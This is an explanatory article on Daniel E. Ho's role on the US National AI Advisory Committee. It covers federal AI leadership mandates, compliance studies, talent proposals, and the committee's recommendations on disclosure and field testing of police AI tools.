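# Daniel E. Ho and the National AI Advisory Committee

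## The committee and Ho's place on it

Daniel E. Ho is a law professor at Stanford University who studies how government agencies use and regulate artificial intelligence. In April 2022, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo appointed him to a three-year term on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The committee published annual reports and shorter papers on subjects such as AI literacy, government purchasing and the reporting of AI failures. It issued most of them in the name of the whole committee, so it is hard to say how much of the advice was Ho's.

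### What Congress set up

Congress provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense authorization law adopted in January 2021. The Act gives the committee thirteen subjects to study, listed at the back of its Year 1 report (NAIAC, 2023). Some are broad, like American competitiveness in AI or the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Others are administrative: how well the government manages and coordinates its own AI programs, how it divides money among them, and how AI could improve operations such as health care and disaster recovery. One covers accountability, including who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law.

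On all of these, the committee only gives advice. It cannot issue regulations, allocate funds or give orders to agencies, so a recommendation has an effect only if the President, an agency or Congress acts on it. The Act requires the committee to report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year of enactment and at least every three years after that. The first deadline had already passed when Raimondo appointed the members.

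The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels that advise the executive branch, requires the committee to work largely in public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the committee's affairs for the Commerce Department and ensures that it follows these rules. NIST announces meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In one such notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), NIST invited the public to attend a session on October 19, 2023, in person or online, and named the Designated Federal Officer, the government official assigned to the committee. Anyone may also send written comments, which NIST posts on a page called *NAIAC Public Comments*. The committee had received 51 comments by March 2023.

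The committee held three public meetings in its first year and met almost monthly in its second. Stanford's law school and its Institute for Human-Centered AI, where Ho is an associate director, hosted the October 2022 meeting.

### The members

The Commerce Department called for nominations in September 2021 and received 487 by the deadline seven weeks later. The Secretary also took suggestions from Congress, industry, scientific bodies and the defense and law enforcement communities. Nominees went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, disclosed their finances and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. In April 2022 the department announced 27 appointees, three times the statutory minimum of nine. They serve three-year terms without pay, and the Secretary may give them a second term.

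Twelve of the 27 members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic. Another, Victoria Espinel, ran BSA, the software industry's trade association. Seven were academics, and the other seven came from nonprofits, foundations, policy institutes and the AFL-CIO, the labor federation. Anything the committee adopted by consensus therefore had to be tolerable both to people who sell AI systems and to people who campaign against some uses of them. Members with a financial interest in a matter could not deliberate or vote on it without an exception or a waiver.

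The Year 1 report lists 26 members, because Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned in October 2022 to take a job at the Commerce Department. By May 2024 membership had fallen to 23. Four new members joined that September, according to NAIAC's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), which gives Ho's term as April 2022 to April 2025.

Ho was one of two law professors in the original group. The other, Frank Pasquale, left in February 2024. Practical work with agencies set Ho apart from most of the academics. He directs Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds demonstration projects in AI and data science with public bodies. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor to Biden Administration's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2022) listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Environmental Protection Agency,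 the Labor Department and a California county health department among RegLab's partners. Ho had also co-written *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a 122-page study of how federal agencies use AI, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies make decisions.

Ho held two other federal roles while on the committee. He was a public member of the Administrative Conference, and by May 2023 he was also Senior Advisor on Responsible AI at the Labor Department. Stanford's April 2022 announcement doesn't list the Labor post, so he may have taken it after joining the committee. Committee rules exclude full-time and permanent part-time federal employees from appointment, which suggests that both roles were occasional. The Labor post still matters because the department briefed the committee's working groups and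 the committee's first report includes recommendations to the department.

### From working group to recommendation

MeriTalk reported that the chair, Miriam Vogel, announced five working groups at the first meeting, on May 4, 2022, and that each member was to serve on two. The committee drew the groups' subjects from the duties in the Act. Vogel and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, belonged to all five because of their positions.

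The groups spent several months reading existing statutes and the recommendations of earlier advisory bodies, and taking briefings from agencies and outside experts. Each group then drafted text and brought it to the full committee for deliberation. The resulting report recommends 24 actions under 14 objectives, "ultimately presenting the consensus of the full Committee". The findings reach the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce.

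An annual cycle proved slow after ChatGPT and its rivals arrived, so in the second year the committee rearranged its groups and began issuing short documents as they were ready. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) includes two documents with the same title. A working group on "rights-respecting AI" finished the first in September 2023. It covered how agencies could protect civil rights by using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. In October the full committee issued the second, a recommendation to the President urging agencies to define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields and build the technical capacity to enforce the law against it.

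The committee's public sessions linked the two stages. NIST said the October 19 meeting was for hearing what the working groups had found and identifying "actionable recommendations". For the December 13 meeting, NIST announced that the committee would deliberate on draft findings and recommendations.

The committee calls its formal advice "recommendations" and its findings, statements and explanatory papers "non-decisional". These labels are not fully reliable, since the committee's web page lists the whole Year 1 report, including its 24 recommended actions, under non-decisional documents.

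The Act also required a Law Enforcement Subcommittee, which was separate from the working groups but submitted its proposals through the same process. Ho was not one of its ten members.

### Ho's working groups

In the first year Ho sat on two groups and chaired neither. Leadership in Trustworthy AI, with eleven members under Espinel, looked at how to assess and govern AI systems in the public and private sectors. U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness had nine members under Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy institute. Despite its name, much of this second group's work was about how government is organized and run, a subject very close to Ho's own research. It covered how the National AI Initiative Office operates, how to organize federal AI activities, and which existing legal structures are obstacles.

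Ho's role grew in the second year. In June 2023 the committee replaced the five groups with nine, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, and Ho became co-chair, with Espinel, of the group on regulation and executive action. The announcement lists the groups' subjects but not their members, so it doesn't show whether Ho also belonged to a second group, such as the one on procurement, where his experience with agencies would have been relevant.

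By April 2024 the committee had consolidated again, into five groups. Ho co-chaired Safety, Trust, and Rights with Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society and Christina Montgomery of IBM, and the group had three other members. Its agenda covered worker rights, methods for AI safety, and the tools needed for audits and impact assessments. It also covered how privacy rules can stop agencies from collecting the data they would need to check their own programs for racial and gender disparities. In January 2025 the committee's web page still listed Ho as a co-chair of the group, which had been renamed Rights, Trust and Safety.

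The committee document most closely associated with Ho is probably a July 2023 paper by the regulation group, NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023). Its main argument is that a regulation should fit the harm it is meant to address, because remedies for different harms can work against each other. For example, a tax on energy-intensive computing would be a typical response to AI's environmental harm, but it would make it harder for outsiders to get the computing power they may need to test systems for inaccuracy. Someone concerned about existential risk might want to restrict access to computing, while someone concerned about national competitiveness might want to expand it at home.

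The group set out nine kinds of harm and declined to rank them or judge whether each concern was valid. It then described eight difficulties any regulator would face. A law specific to AI, for example, has to define AI and measure properties such as fairness, for which few agreed measures exist. Risk also varies within a single field, because the same language model can make hiring decisions or merely help applicants find suitable openings. Another difficulty was the shortage of government staff with the technical knowledge to write standards or carry out audits.

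The footnotes cite several of Ho's publications, and the group thanked Christie Lawrence, one of his co-authors, for research help. But the paper has nine authors, including Montgomery, Pasquale and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It carries a disclaimer that its opinions do not represent the full committee and that it makes no formal recommendations. The paper is decent evidence of how Ho's group framed the problem, but it only weakly indicates what Ho himself would regulate.

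### The problem of attribution

The consensus documents are harder to attribute to individual members. The members cautioned in the Year 1 report that it "does not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". Later papers are no easier to attribute. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024), a recommendation on how agencies buy AI, opens with a list of all 23 members then serving, including Ho, and the list does not single out the drafters.

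Some members spoke for themselves in signed perspectives at the end of the Year 1 report. Clark wrote that AI policy needs better measurement and tied many of the committee's proposals to that aim. Haven, Pasquale, Liz O'Sullivan and Amanda Ballantyne signed a joint statement that was close to a partial dissent. They welcomed many of the recommendations but had wanted the committee to anchor its work in a rights-based framework, and they called the report's references to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* "insufficient". They added that the members held a range of views, which the public deserved to see.

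Ho signed none of these pieces, which are in alphabetical order and go straight from Haven's joint statement to Montgomery's. His absence could mean that he was content with the text, preferred to make his points elsewhere, or was busy, but it doesn't show that he disagreed with the four. Two of them, Haven and O'Sullivan, had served with him on the trustworthy AI group, so belonging to a working group is a poor guide to what a member thought of the result.

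The report's structure also doesn't help much in tracing a passage to a working group. There were five groups but only four themes, and the competitiveness group has no matching theme. The proposals on federal AI leadership closely match the competitiveness group's remit but appear under trustworthy AI. Ho sat on both groups, so he may well have contributed to these proposals, but so may Espinel and Paula Goldman of Salesforce, who also sat on both.

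A resemblance between the committee's proposals and Ho's publications does not necessarily mean that he influenced the proposals. Before joining, Ho had co-written a white paper on a "National Research Cloud", a shared pool of computing and federal data for researchers. The Year 1 report endorses the official version of that idea, the National AI Research Resource, but the research and development group handled the subject, and Ho was not in that group. He may have argued for the proposal in the full committee, or it may have had enough support without him.

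The report cites the compliance study that Ho wrote with Lawrence and Isaac Cui on whether agencies had carried out earlier AI mandates, and the committee thanked both co-authors in its acknowledgments. So Ho's research reached the drafters, but we still don't know what he pressed for in discussion or what he gave up to get agreement.

Ho's publications and statements outside the committee are better evidence of his own opinions. When members spoke in a personal capacity, the committee's rules allowed them to mention their membership only if they added that the views were their own and not those of NAIAC, NIST or the Commerce Department.

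## Agency leadership and federal AI talent

The committee's advice on how agencies should manage AI drew heavily on *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a compliance study that Ho, Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui published in December 2022. For most of the mandates they checked, they found no public proof that the government had complied. The committee cited the study repeatedly in its Year 1 report, where it told the President that every agency needed a senior official in charge of AI.

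### What the compliance study checked

The three "pillars" were two executive orders and a statute. Executive Order 13859 of 2019 promoted American leadership in AI and directed agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating it. Executive Order 13960 of 2020 dealt with the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI use cases. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs agencies on carrying out White House policy, to issue guidance on buying and using AI. It also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to create a job category for AI work.

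In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the conference version of the study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split the three texts into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that someone had met each one. They searched for the plans and inventories agency by agency in October and November 2022, checking the web address the rules prescribed, the open web, the agency's own site and the libraries on AI.gov. Where a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

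The study could confirm only about a quarter of the 45 requirements as met. Seven had clearly gone unmet, and the status of the other 26 was unclear, so the study doesn't show that the government ignored most of its duties. But some of the clear failures mattered a lot. OMB had not issued its guidance on buying and using AI, and OPM had neither created the required job category nor estimated how many AI staff agencies needed.

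NAIAC reported that 36 of 40 cabinet-level agencies and independent regulators, or 90%, had not published a regulatory plan. Adding the Agency for International Development, which had published one, makes it 36 of 41, or 88%. The totals of 40 and 41 are estimates, because the order didn't list the agencies it covered, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the interagency committee that was supposed to decide. Some of the 41 may have had little AI to regulate, but that hardly explains why the Transportation Department, which oversees aviation and car safety, had no plan.

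Agencies also put different amounts of effort into the plans they published. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified 11 statutes it could use to regulate AI and four regulatory actions it intended to take.

### Which agencies to count

The share of agencies without a published inventory depends much more on which agencies are counted. The committee put it at about 80% of 220 agencies, but at 56.5% (13 of 23) among large agencies known to use AI.

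The researchers got the 220 by taking a directory of 278 federal agencies and removing the military, intelligence and independent regulatory bodies that the order exempted. The remainder included many small agencies that may have had no AI to report. The 23 were large agencies where *Government by Algorithm*, the 2020 study that Ho co-wrote, had already found AI in use or under trial. Lawrence and colleagues later published six versions of the count. Three count sub-agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration separately, and three count them as part of their parent departments.

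| Agencies counted | Total | No inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, sub-agencies separate | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All, parent level | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| Over 400 employees, sub-agencies separate | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Over 400 employees, parent level | 37 | 21 | 57% |
| Known to use AI, sub-agencies separate | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Known to use AI, parent level | 23 | 11 | 48% |

The treatment of sub-agencies barely affects the failure rate. Excluding small agencies, and then those not known to use AI, lowers it from over three quarters to about half. The last row is slightly uncertain because the researchers wrote in their text that only 11 of the 23 agencies had published an inventory, which would leave 12 without one, while the committee's figure was 13. With so few agencies, each one changes the rate by more than four percentage points.

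The figures for agencies known to use AI are the most informative, because those agencies had something to report. OMB later gave another reason to distrust the 80% figure. In August 2023, a spokesperson told FedScoop that this was the first year small agencies had to take part (*OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*). If so, many of the 220 agencies were not yet expected to file when the researchers looked. The spokesperson also said that an agency without AI must post a statement saying so, which the order had left unclear. The safest reading is therefore that about half of the agencies clearly required to post an inventory had not done so.

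The inventories that did exist were incomplete. The Energy Department listed 45 AI uses from three of its offices, although its fossil energy office alone had advertised more than 60 AI projects two years earlier.

Lawrence and colleagues named eight agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation soon after their study, including the Treasury, the Transportation Department and OPM itself. The researchers didn't claim that the study caused this. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress and had no stake in Ho's study, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information or correct their data.

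### A senior official in every agency

When the committee wrote its first report, no law or order required agencies to put a senior official in charge of AI. Executive Order 13960 asked them to name someone to coordinate the order's implementation, but they could give the job to junior staff. By contrast, a 2018 law required each agency to appoint a Chief Data Officer, and OMB followed with a memorandum explaining the role.

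NAIAC recommended the same sequence for AI. The President would order agencies to designate a senior official with enough staff and authority, and OMB would explain how to choose and empower that person. The order would cover at least the cabinet departments and the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which are the largest or most important for the budget. The official would decide whether an AI tool was appropriate, oversee its use, look for pilot projects and check that purchases met the government's principles for trustworthy AI. An agency could create a separate Chief AI Officer or give the work to its existing technology chief, as long as the work came with extra resources.

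Each agency would also write its own AI strategy, covering topics such as testing and how to make vendors back up their claims. Deputy secretaries would discuss AI at regular meetings led by OMB.

The committee also wanted more central staff. The National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence it had three full-time staff, all on loan. The committee asked for at least six permanent staff. It proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government and an Emerging Technology Council, possibly led by the Vice President. To pay for existing mandates, it urged the President to seek larger appropriations for OMB, OPM and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies.

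This advice plausibly follows from the study, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lawrence, Cui and Ho measured whether documents existed but did not test why some were missing. They blamed a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, but acknowledged that agencies might also have discounted an order issued in the last weeks of a presidency. They did not compare agencies that had a senior AI official with agencies that lacked one. HHS is a suggestive case because it wrote the most thorough plan and, according to Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership*, already had a chief AI officer position by April 2023. But it had also worked extensively on an AI strategy, which may explain the plan equally well.

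A new official would not have fixed the mandates' vague drafting either. The researchers' first recommendation was that mandates specify which agencies must comply, what counts as AI and how to interpret silence. The committee adopted only part of this, asking that any new order name the agencies it covered.

### Recruiting and training AI staff

The committee described an "acute digital talent shortage" in the federal government. One agency told GAO in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. The committee blamed uncompetitive salaries, slow hiring and security clearances, and a lack of training for existing staff.

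Three of its main proposals came from the National Security Commission on AI, an earlier federal advisory body that issued its final report in 2021:

- A United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled on the military academies. It would start with a class of 500, and graduates would owe five years of government service.
- A National Reserve Digital Corps of civilians who would work for agencies for up to 38 days a year as advisors, instructors or developers.
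- Federal job categories for AI, data science, software development and related work. Congress had already ordered OPM to create one for AI.

NAIAC credited the commission for all three ideas. Two NAIAC members had direct ties to the commission. Yll Bajraktari had been its executive director, and David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, had advised it. NAIAC mainly broadened the ideas. The commission had planned a technical curriculum for the academy, and NAIAC added public administration and the study of how technology affects society. It also wanted the reserve corps and the new job categories to include AI ethicists and social researchers.

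The other proposals are not credited in this way. The committee suggested an agreement with existing colleges, whose students would study AI on the same five-year terms, so that the government could train several times as many people as the academy could alone. Current employees would get incentives to take courses, and all federal employees could take an introduction to AI like Finland's *Elements of AI*. The committee also asked the administration to strengthen its existing small technology teams, including the U.S. Digital Service and 18F, a group of technologists at GSA who built software for other agencies.

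These measures would take effect at very different speeds. An academy that opened in 2024 would not have produced four-year graduates until 2028. A reservist could start much sooner, but someone who works 38 days a year can't oversee an agency's AI systems. The proposals for training and the existing teams were therefore the most likely to help within the committee's term.

The committee noted that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, while the main skilled-worker visa, the H-1B, was capped at 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. It recommended lowering barriers to immigration but did not propose a new cap. Lower barriers would help the government only indirectly, since most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens.

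### The four members' objection

The leadership advice is mostly about who should be in charge. Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, the four members who had asked for a rights-based framework, thought the committee had said too little about what those leaders should try to achieve. In their joint statement, reprinted in Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, they used as their model the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House had published in October 2022.

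They wrote that AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that executive orders and agency initiatives would not be enough. They wanted Congress to legislate, beginning with data privacy. They also wanted audits in which the public could take part, and impact assessments that led to remedies for people harmed by AI systems. The subjects they considered neglected included policing and low-wage workers whom algorithms increasingly hire, monitor and fire.

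The committee did not print a reply, but its report includes some of what the four wanted. The introduction lists beliefs close to the *Blueprint*'s principles, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and recourse to a human, and it tells agencies to advance civil rights in their AI strategies. The chair and vice chair also wrote that the members of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee, which the four wanted convened immediately, had just been approved. Christina Montgomery's statement favors regulation based on the level of risk, but it doesn't mention the other four.

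The objection has some merit against the leadership plan in particular, because a Chief AI Officer who must both promote and restrain AI needs a way to choose between those duties, and the committee left much of that to each agency. But a rights framework also needs someone with the authority to apply it, so the two approaches are more complementary than they appear in the dispute.

### Chief AI Officers after 2023

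President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and OMB followed in March 2024 with a memorandum, M-24-10. Together they required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers within 60 days and publish compliance plans within 180. The largest agencies also had to set up AI governance boards. This closely matched the sequence the committee had recommended.

Ho then helped check the results in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025), which drew on public records as of October 2024 and interviews with a group of Chief AI Officers. Of 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named their officer and 30 had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use. Of all 266 agencies in the study, only 80 had named an officer.

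The researchers contrasted the 86% of large agencies that had filed with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The improvement is real, but the comparison overstates it because the 12% figure covers 41 agencies and plans for regulating AI, while the 86% figure covers a different group of 35 agencies and their own use of AI. Ho was also assessing a policy that his committee had recommended. The Administrative Conference, where he was a public member, commissioned the work. OMB did not immediately comment on the findings when FedScoop asked.

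About 89% of the named officers already had another major job, often as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. The committee had accepted such double roles on the condition that resources came with them, but 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, agencies that did make a request asked for an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work, enough to pay for perhaps one or two experts. Many agencies seem to have named an officer without providing much of the support that was supposed to come with the role.

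It is hard to say how much the committee influenced the order. The timing and design are consistent with influence, but Wang and colleagues described Chief AI Officers as a "widely espoused, bipartisan recommendation", and the Defense Department and HHS already had such posts. The White House also announced in May 2023, the date on the committee's report, that OMB would release draft AI guidance that summer, so work on the guidance was probably already under way. The committee may have helped settle the details or given officials political cover for a decision they were going to make anyway, but nothing in the public record shows that the order would have been different without it.

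President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced its 2024 memorandum with M-25-21, which put more weight on speeding up adoption but kept the Chief AI Officers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires the inventories every year, and FedScoop judged that the second Trump administration had changed the process but kept its main features. Congress had also written the inventory requirement into the defense authorization act for 2023, so an incoming president could not revoke it alone.

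Fifty-six agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some of that growth may reflect better reporting, but the same officials still have about twice as many known systems to oversee.

### Hiring, cuts and the Tech Force

The talent proposals were less successful. Executive Order 14110 called for a surge in AI hiring, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. As Wang and colleagues noted, GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the AI management and talent requirements it checked, which were due by March 2024. But 200 recruits were few for a government in which one agency alone had reported 2,000 digital vacancies. Shortages of money and expertise were among the most common obstacles to responsible AI use that agencies described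 in their compliance plans that autumn.

The new administration then dismantled much of what the committee had wanted to build on. In January 2025 it turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, and in March GSA closed 18F. After cuts across the government, the Atlantic Council asked whether enough expertise and funding would remain to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. Agencies' 2025 plans suggest that they faced constraints besides staffing. FedScoop found that data and computing infrastructure were among the barriers agencies named most often, and the Transportation Department wrote that it had ideas but faced "structural impediments to execution".

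In December 2025, OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies. The program is much larger than the 2024 surge. It is closer to the committee's advice on short-term talent than to the academy, since recruits have already trained elsewhere and serve two years instead of five. A persistent shortage of technical staff explains this resemblance better than the committee's advice does, because the program came two and a half years after the committee's report, under a different administration, and after the government closed a team that the committee had asked it to strengthen.

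## AI in policing and government services

NAIAC left criminal justice out of its Year 1 report, probably because Congress had assigned the subject to the separate Law Enforcement Subcommittee. The subcommittee began work in August 2023 and over the next thirteen months wrote five recommendations that the full committee adopted. Four would make federal police agencies disclose more about their AI, and the fifth concerns testing it in the field. The committee also advised on how agencies buy AI and on the data they need to detect discrimination.

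### The subcommittee and Ho

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the ten-member subcommittee. Armando Aguilar was an assistant chief of the Miami police. Two members worked for companies that sell to police forces: Anthony Bak of the data analysis company Palantir and Benji Hutchinson of Rank One Computing, which makes face recognition software. Esha Bhandari came from the American Civil Liberties Union and Rashawn Ray from the AIR Equity Initiative. The other academics were Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist at Stanford; Farhang Heydari, a law professor at Vanderbilt; and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO was the only person on both the subcommittee and the main committee.

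The policing papers all credit the subcommittee with preparing them, and there is no sign that Ho helped to draft them. NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) do not list Ho among the members and NIST staff at the April 5 session, where the subcommittee voted on two of the five papers. The committee recorded only that a quorum had approved the four disclosure papers, so Ho may not have voted on them. He very probably supported the field testing paper, which records approval by the full membership.

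Ho may also have spoken about policing in the full committee. NAIAC (2024) set aside 75 minutes of its July 22 agenda for a discussion of police face recognition, but the agenda doesn't list who took part. The subcommittee cited his compliance study in a footnote about the Justice Department's AI inventory.

### What the inventories left out

That inventory was the subcommittee's first target. The federal Chief Information Officers Council had issued guidance that let agencies leave out "sensitive" uses of AI, including some in law enforcement. As a result, the subcommittee wrote in NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024), the Justice Department's 2022 inventory was one page long and listed one use, an FBI system for analyzing crime tips. It omitted face recognition, which the FBI had used in investigations for almost a decade. GAO had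 also found significant use of face recognition at three other Justice agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Marshals Service. The department added a few entries in 2023 but still omitted face recognition and license plate readers.

GAO nonetheless concluded in its 2023 audit of the inventories that the Justice Department had met every requirement. GAO explained that the department had deemed the missing programs sensitive, which the guidance allowed it to do without any outside check.

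The subcommittee proposed that every police use of AI "begin with a strong presumption in favor of public disclosure". An agency could withhold information only if releasing it would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or put officers or the public at risk. The agency would have to document each decision to withhold and get its Chief AI Officer's approval, subject to further oversight.

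Police have some legitimate need for secrecy, since criminals who know how a tool works may be able to evade it. The subcommittee had listed "criminal circumvention" as a cost of transparency in NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024). It argued that an agency can reveal that it has a tool, and roughly when it uses it, without revealing operational details. The FBI had already described its face recognition system in a public privacy assessment in 2019, so leaving the system out of the inventory protected very little. Heydari said in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* that most people would probably guess that the police use such tools.

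This reply is convincing for face recognition, but less so for a tool nobody suspects the police of having. Bambauer told FedScoop that an agency could still invoke the exception if it documented why revealing "its use at all" would compromise something very important. The adopted text is stricter, because it says the exception should not cover the general existence of a technology. It is also vague about oversight. The subcommittee didn't say who should review the decision besides the Chief AI Officer, who works for the agency that wants the secrecy.

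A second exception covered AI "embedded within common commercial products", such as word processors and map navigation. The subcommittee saw no point in making agencies list Microsoft Office or iPhones when they use them as everyone else does. But companies also sell face recognition and license plate readers on the open market, and an analyst could build a model for predicting crime in Excel. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) proposed that the exception should never cover police uses that affect people's rights or safety, because the purpose of the use matters more than whether anyone can buy the product.

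### Use policies and yearly reports

An inventory entry shows that an agency has a tool but says little about what its officers may do with it. OMB's draft guidance of November 2023 required agencies to assess the impact of high-risk AI, monitor it and train its users, but did not explicitly require a written policy on its use. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommended one for each tool that affects rights or safety. The agency would publish the policy if the tool belonged in its inventory. At a minimum, the policy would cover:

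- which purposes and offenses the tool is for, and which are off limits
- who may use it, with what training, and whether a supervisor or court must approve first
- what legal and evidentiary standards apply to each use
- what data the agency collects, how long it keeps them and with whom it shares them
- how officers document each use and how supervisors review it

The subcommittee's case was partly practical. Police departments already rely on policy manuals, and the lack of a written policy can count against them in court. Residents need to read the rules to judge how their community is policed, and smaller agencies could borrow policies from larger ones. The federal government had also set a precedent by requiring departments that bought body-worn cameras with certain grants to have policies for them.

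The idea for yearly reports came partly from a visit to Miami. When members asked how often the city's police used face recognition, the answer was "around 40" times a year, according to FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?*. Bambauer said the figure changed the impression that such tools track everyone everywhere. A tool that seems harmless might also look different if officers used it thousands of times.

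NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) recommended that agencies publish how often they used each high-risk tool, what they used it for and what roles its users held. Agencies would also report the total cost, including any share paid by grants or private donors, and any use on behalf of other agencies. The Justice Department would set the detailed reporting requirements for each kind of tool. A report on gunshot detectors, for example, would give the areas with sensors, the number of alerts and the investigations that followed.

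The main objection was the burden on agencies. The subcommittee had tabled the proposal once before approving it in April 2024. Bak said that agencies' computer systems should be able to produce the figures very easily. Hutchinson agreed that the task was not overly complex, though he expected it to be difficult to get federal, state and local agencies to follow one standard. The subcommittee responded by using the offense categories that police already use when reporting crimes to the FBI. Both men worked for vendors, so they knew the software well but would not be doing the agencies' paperwork. A better sign that the burden is tolerable is that several local police departments already publish usage figures through a portal run by Flock Safety, a company that sells license plate readers.

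### What a field test adds

The fifth recommendation deals with whether a tool works. Police often rely on the manufacturer's own tests, which may lack independent verification and take place under "relatively sterile conditions" (NAIAC, *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools*, 2024).

The subcommittee used the example of a scanner that looks for weapons in bags. In a laboratory, researchers pack the bags themselves, so they know which ones hold weapons. Suppose the scanner catches 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 1% of harmless bags. If half the bags in the laboratory hold weapons, 99% of its alerts are correct. But at an entrance where one bag in 1,000 holds a weapon, about ten out of eleven alerts are false, even though the scanner works as well as before. Officers would mostly search innocent people, which no one could predict from the laboratory score alone.

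A field test also measures what officers do with the results. Officers may trust a wrong match too readily, or use the tool mainly in some neighborhoods. The subcommittee suggested measuring the share of cases solved, false searches and arrests, officers' hours, lost privacy and public trust, and comparing many of these across demographic groups. To tell whether the tool improved any of these measures, a department needs a baseline for each from similar cases handled without the tool.

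Field tests have their own weakness, because the true answer is often unknown. If guards search only the bags that the scanner flags, nobody learns how many weapons it missed. A department therefore needs both kinds of test.

The subcommittee ranked six ways to make the comparison, from most to least rigorous:

| Method | What it requires | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind randomized trial | Random assignment, and officers who can't tell whether a lead came from the AI | Officers may find out |
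| Randomized trial | Random assignment of cases or officers | Officers may share what they learn with the control group; withholding the tool may be unethical |
| Staggered rollout | Different precincts start at different times | Precincts may not be comparable |
| Difference-in-differences | Data from before and after, plus a place without the tool | The other place may follow a different trend |
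| Before and after | Data from before the tool arrived | Other changes, such as a pandemic |
| Matched case study | At least one similar case without the tool | Very few cases |

The subcommittee's main illustration was a study of Miami's Real Time Crime Center, which sends information to officers as they respond to violent crimes. Cases with the center's help had 66% higher odds of being solved than similar cases without it. Because odds differ from probability, this would mean an increase from 40% to about 53% if police would otherwise solve 40% of such cases. The researchers adjusted for neighborhood, crime type and other features of each case, but they did not assign the center's help at random, so the center may have helped with cases that were easier to solve for other reasons. The study also evaluated the center's technologies together, so it can't show how much any one AI tool contributed.

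### Cost and risk in testing

OMB's March 2024 memorandum already required federal agencies to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions. NAIAC asked OMB to recommend a more specific form of testing, with a baseline, a stated method and measures that matter to the community. Agencies would have to publish their plans and results, even for tools they decided not to adopt. An agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under the same use policy and similar conditions.

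NAIAC's July 2024 draft tied the recommendation to a detailed checklist. The final version offers the checklist only as an example, and Bambauer said it was not meant as a fixed set of rules. The committee unanimously approved the accompanying findings in September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*.

Members were more cautious about local police. In April the subcommittee set aside an option to require state and local agencies to run tests without funding. The final text instead proposes federal grants and voluntary tests across several sites. Bambauer had expected the Miami police to complain about the burden, but they told her that testing "wasn't onerous". Miami is a weak guide to other departments, though, because it has a well-equipped crime center and its assistant chief sat on the subcommittee.

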